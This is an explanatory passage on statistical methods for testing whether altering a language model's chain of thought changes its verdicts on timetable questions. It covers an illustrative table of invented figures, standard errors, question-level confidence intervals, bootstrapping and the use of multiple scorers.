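Suppose an experimenter tests 200 timetable questions, including those the model first got wrong, and for each question samples 20 continuations after a reworded claim and 20 after an altered one. The table shows how often the model reaches the verdict that the altered claim implies. All figures are invented.

| Original verdict | Questions | After rewording | After alteration | Difference |
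|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 120 | 5% | 75% | 70 points |
| Wrong | 80 | 10% | 55% | 45 points |
| All | 200 | 7% | 67% | 60 points |

The main result is 60 points. The 70-point figure covers only correct answers, and any report of it should say so. Experimenters should count unreadable responses or show how much dropping them changes the result. Pan and Pan counted them as failures, and leaving them out reduced GLM-5.3's gap only from 7.4 to 7.1 points.

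The number of continuations needed depends on the conclusion being drawn. Macar and colleagues argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to judge causal influence. If the true rate for a question is 50%, an estimate from 20 continuations has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 from 100. Twenty continuations per question may be enough to estimate an average over 200 questions, but not to support a conclusion about a single question.

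The interval should reflect the number of questions as well. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95% interval is

60 ± 1.96 × 40 / √200 ≈ 60 ± 5.5

or about 54 to 66 points. Treating the 4,000 continuations in each condition as independent would make it too narrow, because continuations of the same question tend to resemble one another. An experimenter can also use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 200 questions with replacement, keeps each question's continuations together and recalculates the effect.

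If a person or a language model has to interpret the verdicts, the experimenter should use at least two scorers and publish their full instructions, as Young recommends. If one scorer gives an effect of 60 points and another gives 48, the report should include both, because the interval from 54 to 66 around the first figure covers only the variation between questions.
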